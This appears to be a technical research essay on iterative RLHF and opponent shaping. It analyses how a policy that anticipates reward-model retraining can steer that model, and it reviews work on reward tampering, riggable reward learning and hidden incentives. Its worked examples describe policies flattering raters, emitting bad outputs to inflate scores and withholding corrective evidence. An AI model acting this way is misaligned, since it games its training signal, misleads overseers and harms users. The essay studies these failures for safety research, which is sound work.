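For squared error, the extra part equals −e(y) ḡᵀH⁻¹∇r(y), while LOLA's shaping reward is −η e(y) ḡᵀ∇r(y). The only difference is that LOLA uses η where the full calculation uses H⁻¹. If the reward model starts from its best fit, Δφ is zero and the LookAhead term disappears, so LOLA's gradient is the standard policy gradient plus a one-step version of the steering term.

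One step usually captures only a small part of the response. Near the best fit, the fraction it captures in any direction is η times the curvature of the loss in that direction. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 0.5, one step captures 5 per cent of the full response, 20 steps about 64 per cent, and 60 steps about 95 per cent. LOLA therefore underestimates the policy's influence most in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

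The relation is simplest in the earlier example, where the reward model gives A and B the same score φ. A is labeled 1, B is labeled 0, and p is the share of A. After full retraining, the policy's reward is p, which has slope 1 in p, and all of that slope comes from steering. After one step, the reward is φ − η(φ − p), which has slope η. The loss has curvature 1 here, so LOLA captures a fraction η of the full effect.

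Like the guarantees for performative prediction, the derivation requires a strongly convex loss, so that the best fit is unique and H is invertible. Gauthier and colleagues checked a small network at 81 points during training and found negative curvature at every one, which violates this condition. They also compared the steering correction calculated with H⁻¹ to the one calculated without it, as in LOLA. The two gave similar policy-gradient directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This suggests that omitting H⁻¹ may have little effect on direction in that network. The similarity doesn't show that either vector is the true derivative of a retrained reward model, because the formula no longer has that meaning when H has negative curvature.

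### The missing link between the two literatures

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* cites no LOLA papers among its 81 references. Gauthier and colleagues derive their result from bilevel optimisation, the study of optimisation problems that contain another optimisation problem. They say that Makar-Limanov and colleagues had already made the policy the leader in 2024 and solved the game with nested gradient steps, but had not written out the steering term.

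A literature search in October 2026 found no paper that applies LOLA by name to a reward model retrained on a policy's outputs. The closest match was *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, which covers commitment, bilevel structure and opponent shaping in one section. Other work on shaping and language models concerns different learners. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* the other learner is another agent, and the LessWrong post discusses how AI systems might shape people's behaviour.

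In several papers, the scorer predicts the policy instead. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), the leader is a provider who already has a reward model of a user's preferences. The provider may give the language model a different reward function, within a fixed bound, and chooses it to maximise the user's expected utility after the language model has responded to it. In F(θ), by contrast, the leader's objective is the policy's score.

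*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) also anticipates in this direction. Its agents learn functions that give rewards to other agents. Each agent adjusts these rewards after the recipients update, based on how their policies changed, while LOLA predicts an update that has not yet happened. According to the paper, waiting gives a more accurate measurement with less variance. An RLHF developer could also wait, since the reward model's actual update is available after retraining.

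### When the steering term vanishes

If an unregularised reward model fits the label of every output perfectly, the error e(y) is zero for every output, and so is the gradient of the loss, e(y)∇r(y). Every influence I(y) is therefore zero, and so is the parameter-steering term. Changing how often the policy produces each output doesn't move the best fit, because the same parameters already fit every output.

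In the table example, full retraining gives A the score 1 and B the score 0 for any q above zero, so the policy's reward is 1 − q. The slope of this reward in q is −1, and all of it comes from the standard policy gradient at the retrained scores. A developer who finished retraining before each policy update would get the same gradient without any shaping. The result requires q to be above zero because retraining doesn't update B's score if the policy never produces B.

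The fit has to be perfect for every output whose probability the policy can change, not just have an average error of zero, because the steering term compares outputs with one another. Disagreement among raters does not by itself prevent a perfect fit in the pointwise case, where the loss pulls the score towards the average label.

Steering remains when something keeps the reward model from fitting all the labels. The model may have too few parameters, as in the example with a shared score, or it may be regularised. Suppose the table's loss includes a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of squared scores, and half the answers are A. Retraining then gives A a score of 0.833 instead of 1, and B a score of 0. The standard policy gradient with respect to the share of A is 0.833. The steering term adds 0.139, because more data on A would reduce the penalty's relative weight and raise A's score. The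 policy therefore gains from steering even though the labels are correct and neither answer is overrated.

### The claim of alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues formally define alignment collapse as the failure of standard iterative RLHF to reach the leader's optimum. They say that retraining reinforces the errors the policy exploits. Springer and colleagues used the same term in 2026 for a different problem, the loss of safety during ordinary fine-tuning.

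The word "reinforces" can mislead here, because if the labels are right, training on an overrated output normally lowers its score, as it does for B in the table. An informal appendix to the paper describes a different mechanism, in which the reward model corrects the error, but only after the policy has moved to another region with few labels. The policy therefore avoids the corrections without benefiting repeatedly from the same error.

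The paper also proves, in a simplified setting, that a policy can get stuck. Outputs are vectors, and true worth peaks at a target vector. The reward model scores an output y as wᵀy. In each round the policy chooses y = w/β, which maximizes wᵀy − (β/2)‖y‖² and points in the same direction as w. The reward model's update then adds a multiple of y to w, so w never changes direction. The policy therefore only produces outputs on one line, and the reward model learns nothing about any other direction. Under some conditions on the step size and the starting point, the process converges to a point beyond the output with the highest true worth on that line, where true worth is below its maximum.

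Their equations also give the score at this resting point, which equals the output's true worth without weight decay (a form of regularisation that shrinks w) and is lower with it. The reward model therefore doesn't overrate the output where the policy stops. The slope of the score is wrong, however, because the score keeps rising with vector length after true worth has begun to fall. The policy stays at this output because its penalty balances that slope.

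The total-gradient theorem shows that standard RLHF leaves out a term, but not that restoring it always improves the outputs. F(θ) is the policy's average score after the reward model is retrained, and the outputs' true quality affects it only through the raters' labels. If raters overrate an answer, the restored term can steer the policy towards it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest, based on the linear model and on experiments, that the leader's optimum is better aligned in settings where standard RLHF fails.

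### Three estimates of the steering term

Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimization (FPO) to restore the missing term. FPO adds a correction R(y), scaled by γ, to each output's reward. They give three versions of the correction. The table below uses h(y) in place of their true utility U, because they use one function for both.

| Version | Correction for output y | Requires | Counterpart in LOLA |
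|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | ⟨ḡ, I(y)⟩ | H⁻¹ and labels | Shaping, with full retraining in place of one step |
| Relaxed | −(r(y) − h(y))‖∇r(y)‖² | Labels | Shaping, limited to y's effect on its own score |
| Lookahead | r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y) | Two successive reward models | LookAhead, with the last update in place of the next |

The exact version requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is impractical for a large model. The relaxed version replaces H with the identity matrix, evaluates the formula at the current φ instead of φ*, and replaces ḡ with the gradient of y's own score. The first two simplifications alone would turn the exact correction into LOLA's shaping reward, apart from the factor η, and the third makes relaxed FPO differ from LOLA by more than that factor.

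Gauthier and colleagues connect the relaxed version to TracIn, a method that estimates how a gradient step on one training example changes a model's performance on another. In relaxed FPO the two examples are the same output, so the correction measures how training on y changes y's own score. Because ‖∇r(y)‖² is never negative, overrated outputs never receive a bonus. LOLA's shaping reward can give them one, because its inner product with ḡ can be negative.

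This third simplification changes the result in the two-answer example. LOLA's shaping penalty on B is 1.5ηq, which is small when B is rare, while the relaxed penalty is 1.5γ regardless of B's share. The policy's objective becomes 1 + (0.5 − 1.5γ)q, so the policy stops choosing B once γ exceeds 1/3. Relaxed FPO can remove an overrated answer that LOLA would continue to exploit, but this results from the approximation, not from predicting the reward model's updates more accurately.

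The lookahead version avoids labels when it calculates the correction. After one gradient step on a single output y, the change in y's score is approximately

−η e(y)‖∇r(y)‖²,

which is η times the relaxed correction. Gauthier and colleagues therefore subtract the previous reward model's score from the current one's and use the difference as an estimate. They acknowledge that the argument applies to a step on the same output and that its use for other outputs is an approximation.

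With more than one output in the training data, this approximation leads to LookAhead. Every labelled error that affects the score of y contributes to its change, and for a newly generated y the whole change comes from other outputs, which is the effect the LookAhead reward measures. Like the predicted step in Letcher and colleagues' LookAhead rule, the difference r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y) counts as a constant during differentiation, because it contains no derivative of the reward model's update with respect to θ. The only remaining difference from LookAhead is that the approximation uses the last change to predict the next.

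The example with a shared score separates the two interpretations, which the table example cannot do because LookAhead and shaping give equal rewards there. When the score is shared, every update to φ changes the scores of A and B by the same amount, so r_t − r_{t−1} is identical for both and does not favour either. The shaping term favours A over B by η, and the relaxed correction favours A by γ. Lookahead FPO therefore misses the steering effect, which is the policy's whole gradient here. In the paper's language-model test, both approximations did better than standard RLHF, and the relaxed one had the larger improvement.

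FPO's strength γ replaces LOLA's look-ahead rate, and the two can differ in size. In the paper's simulation with a linear reward model, γ is 0.1 and each reward-model update has an effective learning rate of 0.01, so the correction is ten times what one step of look-ahead would give. One step covers only a small share of the reward model's full response, and a larger γ partly makes up for this. In the two-answer example, a larger γ could determine whether the policy stops producing B. But γ is tuned, so a value that works is not evidence that it matches the reward model's actual response.

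### Pairwise comparisons

With the Bradley–Terry loss, developers compare a policy output y with a second output y′, which Gauthier and colleagues draw from a fixed reference policy. The error becomes δ(y, y′), the reward model's predicted probability that a rater prefers y minus the true probability. The relevant score is the margin m = r(y) − r(y′). LOLA's shaping reward for y is then the average over y′ of

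−η δ(y, y′)⟨∇m(y, y′), ḡ⟩.

The implicit effective reward has the same form, with H⁻¹ in place of η. If the current policy generates both outputs, each contributes to the derivative, so the shaping term doubles.

The pairwise version has a complication that the pointwise one lacks. A comparison pushes the two scores apart, so it raises one of them while lowering the other. Return to the table with scores 1 and 1.5, and let the reference output always be A. Raters always prefer A to B, while the reward model gives B a 62 per cent chance of winning. One step lowers B's score by 0.62ηq and raises A's by the same amount, and the policy's average reward becomes

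1 + 0.5q + 0.62ηq(1 − 2q).

The slope is 0.5 + 0.62η(1 − 4q), so LOLA pushes towards B harder than a naive policy would when B makes up less than a quarter of the answers (q < 1/4). Producing a few more B answers creates more comparisons that A wins, which raises the score of the A answers, and these make up most of the policy's output.

This incentive is unrelated to quality, because the overall level of the scores carries no information under the pairwise loss. Adding the same amount to every score leaves a naive policy's gradient unchanged, but it affects LOLA, which differentiates through the change in level. One remedy is to reward the policy for its score minus the reference answer's score, instead of its raw score. The average reward after one step is then 0.5q − 1.24ηq², so anticipation discourages B at every positive share.

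Relaxed FPO avoids the problem in this example because it considers only the effect on y's own score, which falls when B loses a comparison. Its pairwise correction is

−δ(y, y′)⟨∇r(y), ∇m(y, y′)⟩.

The pairwise lookahead version keeps this formula but estimates δ by dividing the last change in the margin by −‖∇m‖². It therefore resembles the shaping term more closely than r_t − r_{t−1} does. However, its information about the error still comes only from a past update, and other comparisons in the training data may also have moved the margin.

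## When does anticipating the reward model's updates help, and when does it do harm?

A policy that anticipates retraining tries to produce outputs that will score well after the reward model is retrained. Gauthier and colleagues call such a policy self-correcting, because it discounts outputs that the reward model overrates and favours those it underrates. Researchers who study agents that learn their own reward functions treat the same foresight as a hazard, because an agent that considers its effect on its future reward function has a reason to push that function towards whatever is easiest to satisfy.

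Gauthier and his co-authors acknowledge part of this hazard, which is that the steering term gives a bonus to outputs that push the reward model into overrating them. An appendix to their paper also describes sycophancy, or tailoring answers to what the user or the reward model seems to prefer, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model this way. The derivation below, which is not from the paper, shows when the steering term acts as a correction and what it corrects towards.

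### Foresight as training on the labels

Let the reward model have an intercept b, a number that it adds to every score. Suppose that b has no regularisation and that developers retrain the model to convergence, with squared error, on the current policy's outputs. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to b is zero. Raising b by one unit raises every score by one unit, so this derivative is simply the average error, and

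E[r(y)] − E[h(y)] = 0.

The average score after retraining therefore equals the average label, whatever the policy produces. The leader's objective becomes

F(θ) = E[h(y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

One intercept for all prompts is enough, because the policy does not choose its prompts. The argument uses only the derivative of the reward model's loss with respect to the intercept b, so the other parameters may be regularised and the loss need not be convex.

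The same holds output by output if H is invertible. The intercept's column in H is the average of ∇r(y), which is ḡ. The vector H⁻¹ḡ therefore has a 1 in the intercept's place and zeros elsewhere, and its inner product with any ∇r(y) is 1. The steering term for squared error, −e(y)ḡᵀH⁻¹∇r(y), reduces to −e(y), and the implicit effective reward is

r(y) − e(y) = h(y).

In this setting, the claim of self-correction is exactly right with respect to the reward model's error. The steering term corrects each output's reward by the full amount of the error, lowering it when the reward model overrates the output and raising it when the model underrates it. The policy cannot steer the reward model into overrating its outputs on average, because the average error is always zero.

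The exact correction gives the policy the same gradient it would get if developers had raters label its outputs and used the labels directly as rewards. Developers use reward models to avoid this labeling, but the exact correction requires it too.

Whether training on the labels is a good thing depends on the raters. The score of any output can be split into

r(y) = U(y) + [h(y) − U(y)] + [r(y) − h(y)],

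that is, true worth plus the raters' error plus the reward model's error. A naive policy raises the sum, so it can exploit both errors. A foresighted policy under the conditions above raises only the first two terms. It no longer exploits the reward model's error, but the raters' error remains in full. If the two errors have opposite signs, removing the reward model's error can make matters worse, as in the earlier example of the wrong medical answer.

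### Where the result fails

Penalizing the intercept or retraining only partially can make the reward model's average score differ from the average label. If the loss includes a penalty of ½λb² on the intercept b, the average score after full retraining is the average label minus λb. If developers instead take one gradient step with learning rate η, and only the intercept changes, the average score becomes (1 − η) times the old average score plus η times the average label. One-step LOLA then trains on a mixture of scores and labels, and when η is small, the mixture is mostly scores.

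Stored data also weaken the result. Let a share w of the training data come from the current policy and the rest from earlier rounds. The average error is then zero over the whole collection but not necessarily over the current outputs, and

average score = average label + ((1 − w)/w) × (average amount by which the reward model underrates the stored outputs).

When 5 of the 50 outputs are new, as in one of the simulations by Gauthier and his co-authors, the factor (1 − w)/w is 9. A foresighted policy could therefore score well above its labels by producing outputs that lead the reward model to underrate older ones.

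The result does not carry over directly to Bradley–Terry fitting. The intercept cancels from every comparison, so the loss's derivative with respect to it is zero for any fit, and the average score is not tied to the raters' judgements. A version of the result holds when all the policy's outputs share one score φ and a fixed reference answer scores 0. Full retraining then sets σ(φ) equal to the policy's average win rate against the reference answer, so φ is 0.41 at a win rate of 60 per cent and 1.39 at 80 per cent. In this case, anticipating the retraining does favour outputs that raters prefer. However, an ordinary reward model has no parameter that changes only the scores of the policy's outputs.

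If the intercept is missing, foresight can do harm even when every label equals true worth. Take a reward model r = φx with φ = 1, where x is a single measured feature of the output. A good output has x = 1 and label 1, and a bad output has x = −1 and label −5. If a share q of the policy's outputs is bad, full retraining gives φ = 1 + 4q, and the policy's average score is

(1 + 4q)(1 − 2q) = 1 + 2q − 8q².

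This is highest at q = 1/8, so the foresighted policy produces a bad output one time in eight. It does so because the bad labels increase φ, which raises the scores of all the good outputs. Its average score rises from 1 to 1.125, while the average label falls from 1 to 0.25. At the start, the reward model overrates the bad output by 4 points, and the steering term adds a bonus of 4 instead of a penalty. A naive policy would never give the bad output. With an intercept, the reward model could fit both labels exactly, and the foresighted policy would avoid the bad output too. One-step LOLA gives the bad output only if η exceeds ½.

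### One example with two readings

Another example with the reward model r = φx and φ = 1 shows how much the result depends on the labels. Output 1 has x = 1 and the label 4. Output 2 has x = 2 and the label 2. The reward model scores them 1 and 2, so it underrates output 1 by 3 points and fits output 2 exactly. There is no KL penalty.

A naive policy that gives only output 2 keeps giving it. Retraining the reward model on output 2 changes nothing because that output's score is already correct, and output 2 scores twice as high as output 1 for any positive φ.

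Let p be the share of output 1. One reward-model step at η = 0.25 changes φ to 1 + 0.75p, and the policy's average score becomes

(1 + 0.75p)(2 − p) = 2 + 0.5p − 0.75p²,

which is highest at p = 1/3. The LOLA policy gives output 1 a third of the time mainly because labelling it raises the score of output 2. After the step, output 2 scores 2.5, above its label of 2. LookAhead doesn't do this. It uses the predicted φ, but output 2 still scores higher at that φ, so a LookAhead policy gives only output 2.

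With full retraining, φ becomes 4/(4 − 3p) and the average score is 4(2 − p)/(4 − 3p). The average score increases with p, from 2 at p = 0 to 4 at p = 1, so the policy moves entirely to output 1. Then φ = 4 and output 2 would score 8. A naive policy would switch back to output 2, but the foresighted one stays with output 1 because its objective includes the fall in φ that would follow a switch.

Without an intercept, the steering term no longer exactly cancels the reward model's error. At p = 0 it adds 1.5 to output 1, half the amount by which the reward model underrates that output. At p = 1 it subtracts 12 from output 2, twice the amount by which the reward model overrates that output. In this example the policy still ends up where the labels are highest.

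Output 2 is worth 2 to the user. If the labels are accurate, output 1 is worth 4, and foresight has kept the policy from following a reward model that ranks the two outputs in the wrong order. If output 1 is instead flattery that raters like, it is worth 0 to the user.

| Policy | Share of output 1 | Average worth if output 1 is worth 4 | Average worth if output 1 is flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive or LookAhead | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
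| LOLA, one step at η = 0.25 | 1/3 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Foresight with full retraining | 1 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The scores, labels and gradients are identical in the last two columns, so no measurement inside the training loop can distinguish the correction from the corruption. A developer would need other evidence about the labels, for example from slower, better-informed raters who check a sample of them.

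In the flattery case, the coarse reward model protected the user by accident. It could not represent what raters liked about the flattery (output 1), so it scored that output too low for a naive policy to choose it. A more flexible reward model might fit both labels, and then even a naive policy that tried both outputs would move to the flattery after retraining. This failure can therefore happen without foresight, but foresight can also cause it with a reward model that would otherwise have prevented it.

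### Rigging the reward function

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) develop the case against foresight formally in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, which studies an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it. They call the learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. A weaker property is unriggability, which holds if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise, the process is riggable.

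The main example in "Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 if the parent says banker, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 if the parent says doctor. If the parents always agree, the child can only discover the answer, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother always says banker and the father always says doctor, the child chooses a reward function by choosing a parent, and the process is riggable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, both answers are equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable, but it is still influenceable because the choice of parent can change the answer.

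Unriggability alone does not prevent manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin flip determines whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The expected reward function is the same either way, but deliberately losing is easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

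Armstrong and his co-authors tested the career example in a small gridworld with Q-learning, running each set-up 1,000 times. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, and the father is closer than the mother. Before asking anyone, an agent treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. The researchers take the mother's answer as correct and compare the ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose reward function is the one the mother would name.

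| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate of its reward | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

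In the first row, the agent makes a needless trip to secure the reward function it prefers. In the second, it avoids a question whose answer would lower its reward. The LOLA policy that limited its use of an overrated answer to preserve half of that answer's lead resembles the second agent, because it also withholds evidence that would correct its reward.

By these definitions, a reward model retrained on a policy's outputs is riggable whenever the policy's mix of outputs changes the expected fit. A reward model that fits every label perfectly, however often each output appears, cannot be rigged in this way, for the same reason the steering term vanishes. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs is riggable, and iterative RLHF is such a process.

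They also prove a link between riggable processes and "sacrificing reward with certainty", which means following one policy when another would give more reward under every reward function the agent might learn. An optimal agent with an unriggable process never does this. For any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that an optimal agent does.

The fully foresighted policy in the two-reading example sacrifices reward with certainty, without any relabelling. Retraining can produce any φ from 1 to 4, and at every such φ output 2 scores twice as much as output 1, yet the policy gives only output 1. If the labels are accurate, this is also the best thing it could do for the user, because every reward model that retraining can produce ranks the outputs wrongly. The definition compares policies only by reward functions that the agent might learn, so it is a poor test when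 all of them are wrong. It is a better warning in the flattery case, where the same sacrifice leaves the user with nothing.

The counterfactual remedy makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent maximises the reward function it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. For a reward model, this would mean fitting the model to outputs from a policy that training does not change. If the default policy in the example gave both outputs equally often, φ would be 1.6 whatever the trained policy did, and the trained policy would give output 2. This protects the user from the flattery but also prevents the correction when output 1 really is better. The reward model would also get no labels for new kinds of output, which are a main reason for retraining it.

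### Objectives that ignore the influence

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask which objectives give an agent a reason to interfere with its reward. Designers rely on certain conditions to align the implemented reward function with the intended one, such as the agent not altering the code or distorting the feedback. An agent tampers with its reward function if its influence breaks one of these conditions.

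One example is a grid with rocks and diamonds. The user wants only diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The agent can visit the user to have the function corrected, or stand on certain squares to change it directly. The agent's behaviour depends on which reward function it uses to evaluate the future.

- A standard agent maximises whatever rewards it will receive. It changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.
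- An agent may instead evaluate the future with its current function while anticipating that a changed function would change its later behaviour. It avoids the user, so as to preserve the current function, and collects rocks.
- If it evaluates the future with its current function and plans as though that function will also govern its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or to alter the function. It collects diamonds, as intended.

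Standard RLHF, which holds φ fixed, is most like the agent that ignores future changes. LOLA and the leader's objective F(θ) evaluate the policy with the reward model that its own outputs will produce, as the standard agent does. Gauthier and his co-authors thus restore a term that Everitt and colleagues recommend leaving out. LookAhead falls in between because it uses the predicted reward model but gives the policy no credit for changing it.

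The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they address different failures. Everitt and his co-authors distinguish tampering from gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly specified reward function without changing it. Their objectives remove the incentive to tamper but don't address how to specify a good reward function. Alignment collapse starts with gaming, as the policy exploits errors in the reward model's current scores. Removing the steering term doesn't correct those errors, and restoring it gives the policy an incentive to influence how they change.

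Not every influence on a reward model is tampering. Iterative RLHF is designed to train the reward model on the policy's outputs, so a policy that gives a sincere answer and has it labelled violates none of the designers' assumptions. The policy that gives a bad answer one time in eight to raise the scores of its other answers does violate one, if the designers assume that outputs are attempts to answer well. Anticipating the reward model's updates creates the incentive in both cases, and the designers' assumptions determine whether the influence counts as tampering.

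An agent can also anticipate changes in its reward function without having a reason to bias them. Everitt and his co-authors describe agents that treat feedback as evidence about a fixed intended reward. Under the paper's assumptions, such an agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible. This approach requires the designer to specify how feedback relates to the intended reward, including how far to trust it. In the flattery example, an agent that took every label at face value would still be misled.

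### Influence on the raters

All of this assumes that raters give an output the same label whatever else the policy does. If the policy's outputs gradually change the raters' standards or tastes, the label becomes h(y, θ), and the gradient of the average label gains the term E[∇_θ h(y, θ)]. Following this term would push the policy to make raters more generous. The LOLA gradient for a reward model treats the labels as given, so it omits this term. To include it, a designer would have to add a model of the raters.

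*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people's reward functions as changing over time, partly under the AI system's influence. It shows that methods which assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward the system for changing those preferences. It also compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for change, and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. On this account, predicting the reward model's updates more accurately would not settle whether anticipating them helps or does harm, because the designer must first decide which version of a person's preferences should count.

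### Foresight that nobody programmed

A policy can learn to exploit its influence on the reward model's updates even if its own learning algorithm ignores that influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A learner has an incentive to cause such a shift if the shift would improve its performance, and the incentive is hidden if the learner behaves as if it had none. Ordinary RLHF hides the incentive by holding the reward model fixed during policy training.

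Two small tests check whether an incentive stays hidden. In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other has no variance at the next step and becomes easier to predict. A learner fails the test if it accepts a larger error now to make the next prediction easier.

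The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. The designers want the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. Cooperation, which was a success for LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, here means that the agent has found an incentive its designers wanted to hide.

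Learners trained with ordinary gradient methods almost always passed both tests. After the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, learners in large populations often failed. In the reinforcement-learning test, this happened even when selection took place after every step, so a longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to have a higher reward at the moment of selection.

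Even without outer selection, and though it was set to ignore future rewards, Q-learning failed in three of five runs, cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Its estimates mixed up the effect of the current action with that of the previous one, because the two were usually the same. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a short planning horizon does not guarantee the incentive stays hidden.

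Something similar could happen in RLHF through model selection. Suppose a developer trains several policies, each with its own retrained reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example with good and bad outputs, a policy that happened to give the bad output one time in eight would score 1.125, while a policy that gave only good outputs would score 1. Selection would therefore have the same effect as anticipating the reward model's updates, even though neither policy had computed a steering term.

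Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. The benefits of a learner's influence then go to the next learner in that copy, so selection no longer favours a learner for creating them. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although agents in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. A comparable step in RLHF would be to train one reward model on the outputs of all the competing policies. With the two policies above, φ would be 1.25. The policy with only good outputs would score 1.25 and the other about 0.94, so the better policy would win.

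The remedy, context swapping, was not effective in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster but changed users' interests and the mix of users more. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more of this shift only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders found the incentive.

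## Does LOLA's arrogance carry over to reward models?

Two LOLA learners can do worse together than two naive ones, because each chooses updates meant to make the other concede, and neither concedes. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant. An ordinary reward model cannot behave this way, because it follows its own gradient and does not differentiate through the policy's response. Part of the behaviour does carry over, since a LOLA policy still moves away from points where naive training would converge. Whether that is a fault depends on how good those points are.

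### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues imagine a tandem bicycle whose two riders face opposite ways. They apply forces x and y to the pedals, and a negative force means pedalling backwards. To move coherently they need x ≈ −y, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. The losses are

L¹ = (x + y)² − 2x and L² = (x + y)² − 2y.

Both riders have the same ordinary gradient, 2(x + y − 1), so every pair of forces that sums to 1 is a stable fixed point. At each of these points the two losses sum to zero, and if the riders apply equal force, each loss is zero.

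A LOLA rider does not stay at a fixed point. If rider 1 pedals harder by one unit, rider 2's next step falls by 2α, where α is the look-ahead rate. Each unit of rider 2's force adds 2(x + y) to rider 1's loss, so the shaping term for rider 1 is −4α(x + y). At a fixed point with α = 0.1, this term is −0.4 and the other two terms of the LOLA gradient are zero. Both riders therefore pedal harder, each expecting the other to ease off, and neither does.

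With all three terms, each rider's gradient is

2[(1 − 4α)(x + y) − (1 − 2α)],

which is zero when x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α). At α = 0.1 the total force settles at 4/3 instead of 1, and at equal effort each rider's loss is 4/9, or about 0.44. Letcher and colleagues ran the game 300 times at this rate and found the same average loss. They state that the LOLA total exceeds 1 for every positive α, but this is true only for α below 1/4. From 1/4 upwards the two riders do not settle at all.

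The outcome is different if rider 2 is naive, a case the paper does not work out. The total force then settles at (1 − α)/(1 − 2α), or 1.125 at α = 0.1, but the individual forces keep changing indefinitely. In every step, the LOLA rider's force rises by 0.025 and the naive rider's falls by 0.025. The LOLA rider's loss falls by 0.05 per step, and the naive rider's rises by the same amount.

| Riders (α = 0.1) | x + y | Sum of losses | Individual losses |
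|---|---|---|---|
| Both naive, both LookAhead or both SOS | 1 | 0 | Constant |
| Both LOLA | 4/3 | 0.89 | Constant, 0.44 each at equal effort |
| One LOLA, one naive | 1.125 | 0.28 | LOLA's falls and the naive rider's rises by 0.05 per step |

In the tandem game, both riders end up worse off only if both shape. If only one shapes, it exploits its partner, and their combined loss is still higher than without shaping. But in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner did better against a LOLA agent than against another naive learner. So shaping by one learner can help or harm the other, depending on the game.

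### How SOS restores the fixed points

The shaping term causes the problem, since the LookAhead term vanishes wherever the other learner has stopped updating. Removing the shaping term would turn LOLA into LookAhead, which mostly defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Stable opponent shaping (SOS) keeps the term but multiplies it by a factor p between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step.

Technically, Letcher and colleagues do this with a partial stop-gradient. The learner uses the full predicted step of the other player when it evaluates its loss, but counts only a fraction p of that step's derivative. Write ξ for the ordinary gradients of all players, stacked in one vector, ξ₀ for the same vector with the LookAhead terms added, and S for the stacked shaping terms. LOLA descends along ξ₀ + S, and SOS descends along

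ξ₀ + pS.

The SOS update is LookAhead when p = 0 and LOLA when p = 1. Two criteria each give a value for p, and SOS uses the smaller one.

- **Direction.** If S and ξ₀ have a non-negative inner product, p₁ = 1. Otherwise p₁ is the smaller of 1 and −a‖ξ₀‖²/⟨S, ξ₀⟩, where a is a constant between 0 and 1. The shaping term can then cancel at most a fraction a of the movement along LookAhead's direction.
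- **Distance.** If ‖ξ‖ is below a constant b, also between 0 and 1, then p₂ = ‖ξ‖². Otherwise p₂ = 1. Shaping therefore fades out as the players approach a fixed point.

Suppose the two riders start where LOLA comes to rest, at x + y = 4/3, with a = b = 0.5 as in the paper's tandem experiment. There S and ξ₀ cancel exactly, so p₁ = a = 0.5. The ordinary gradients have length 0.94, which is above b, so p₂ = 1 and SOS halves the shaping term. Each rider's force falls by about 0.027 in the next step. When x + y has dropped to 1.1, p₁ is 0.18 and p₂ is 0.08, and the shaping term is almost gone. In all 300 test runs, SOS reached x + y = 1.

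The central theorem is that SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough and α is small enough. The proof uses the distance criterion. At a fixed point, ‖ξ‖² and its derivative are both zero, so to first order SOS behaves there exactly as LookAhead does, and LookAhead converges. A second result, proved with the direction criterion, is that if SOS converges with a small α, it converges to a fixed point of the game. A third is that SOS almost never converges to a strict saddle, which is a fixed point where the game's Hessian has an eigenvalue with a negative real part.

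These results have limits that matter for reward models. They hold only near a fixed point, so SOS may cycle or diverge if it starts far away. They also require the losses to have three continuous derivatives and the Hessian to be invertible at the fixed point. The tandem game fails the invertibility condition because its fixed points form a line, but direct calculation shows that SOS still converges there at α = 0.1.

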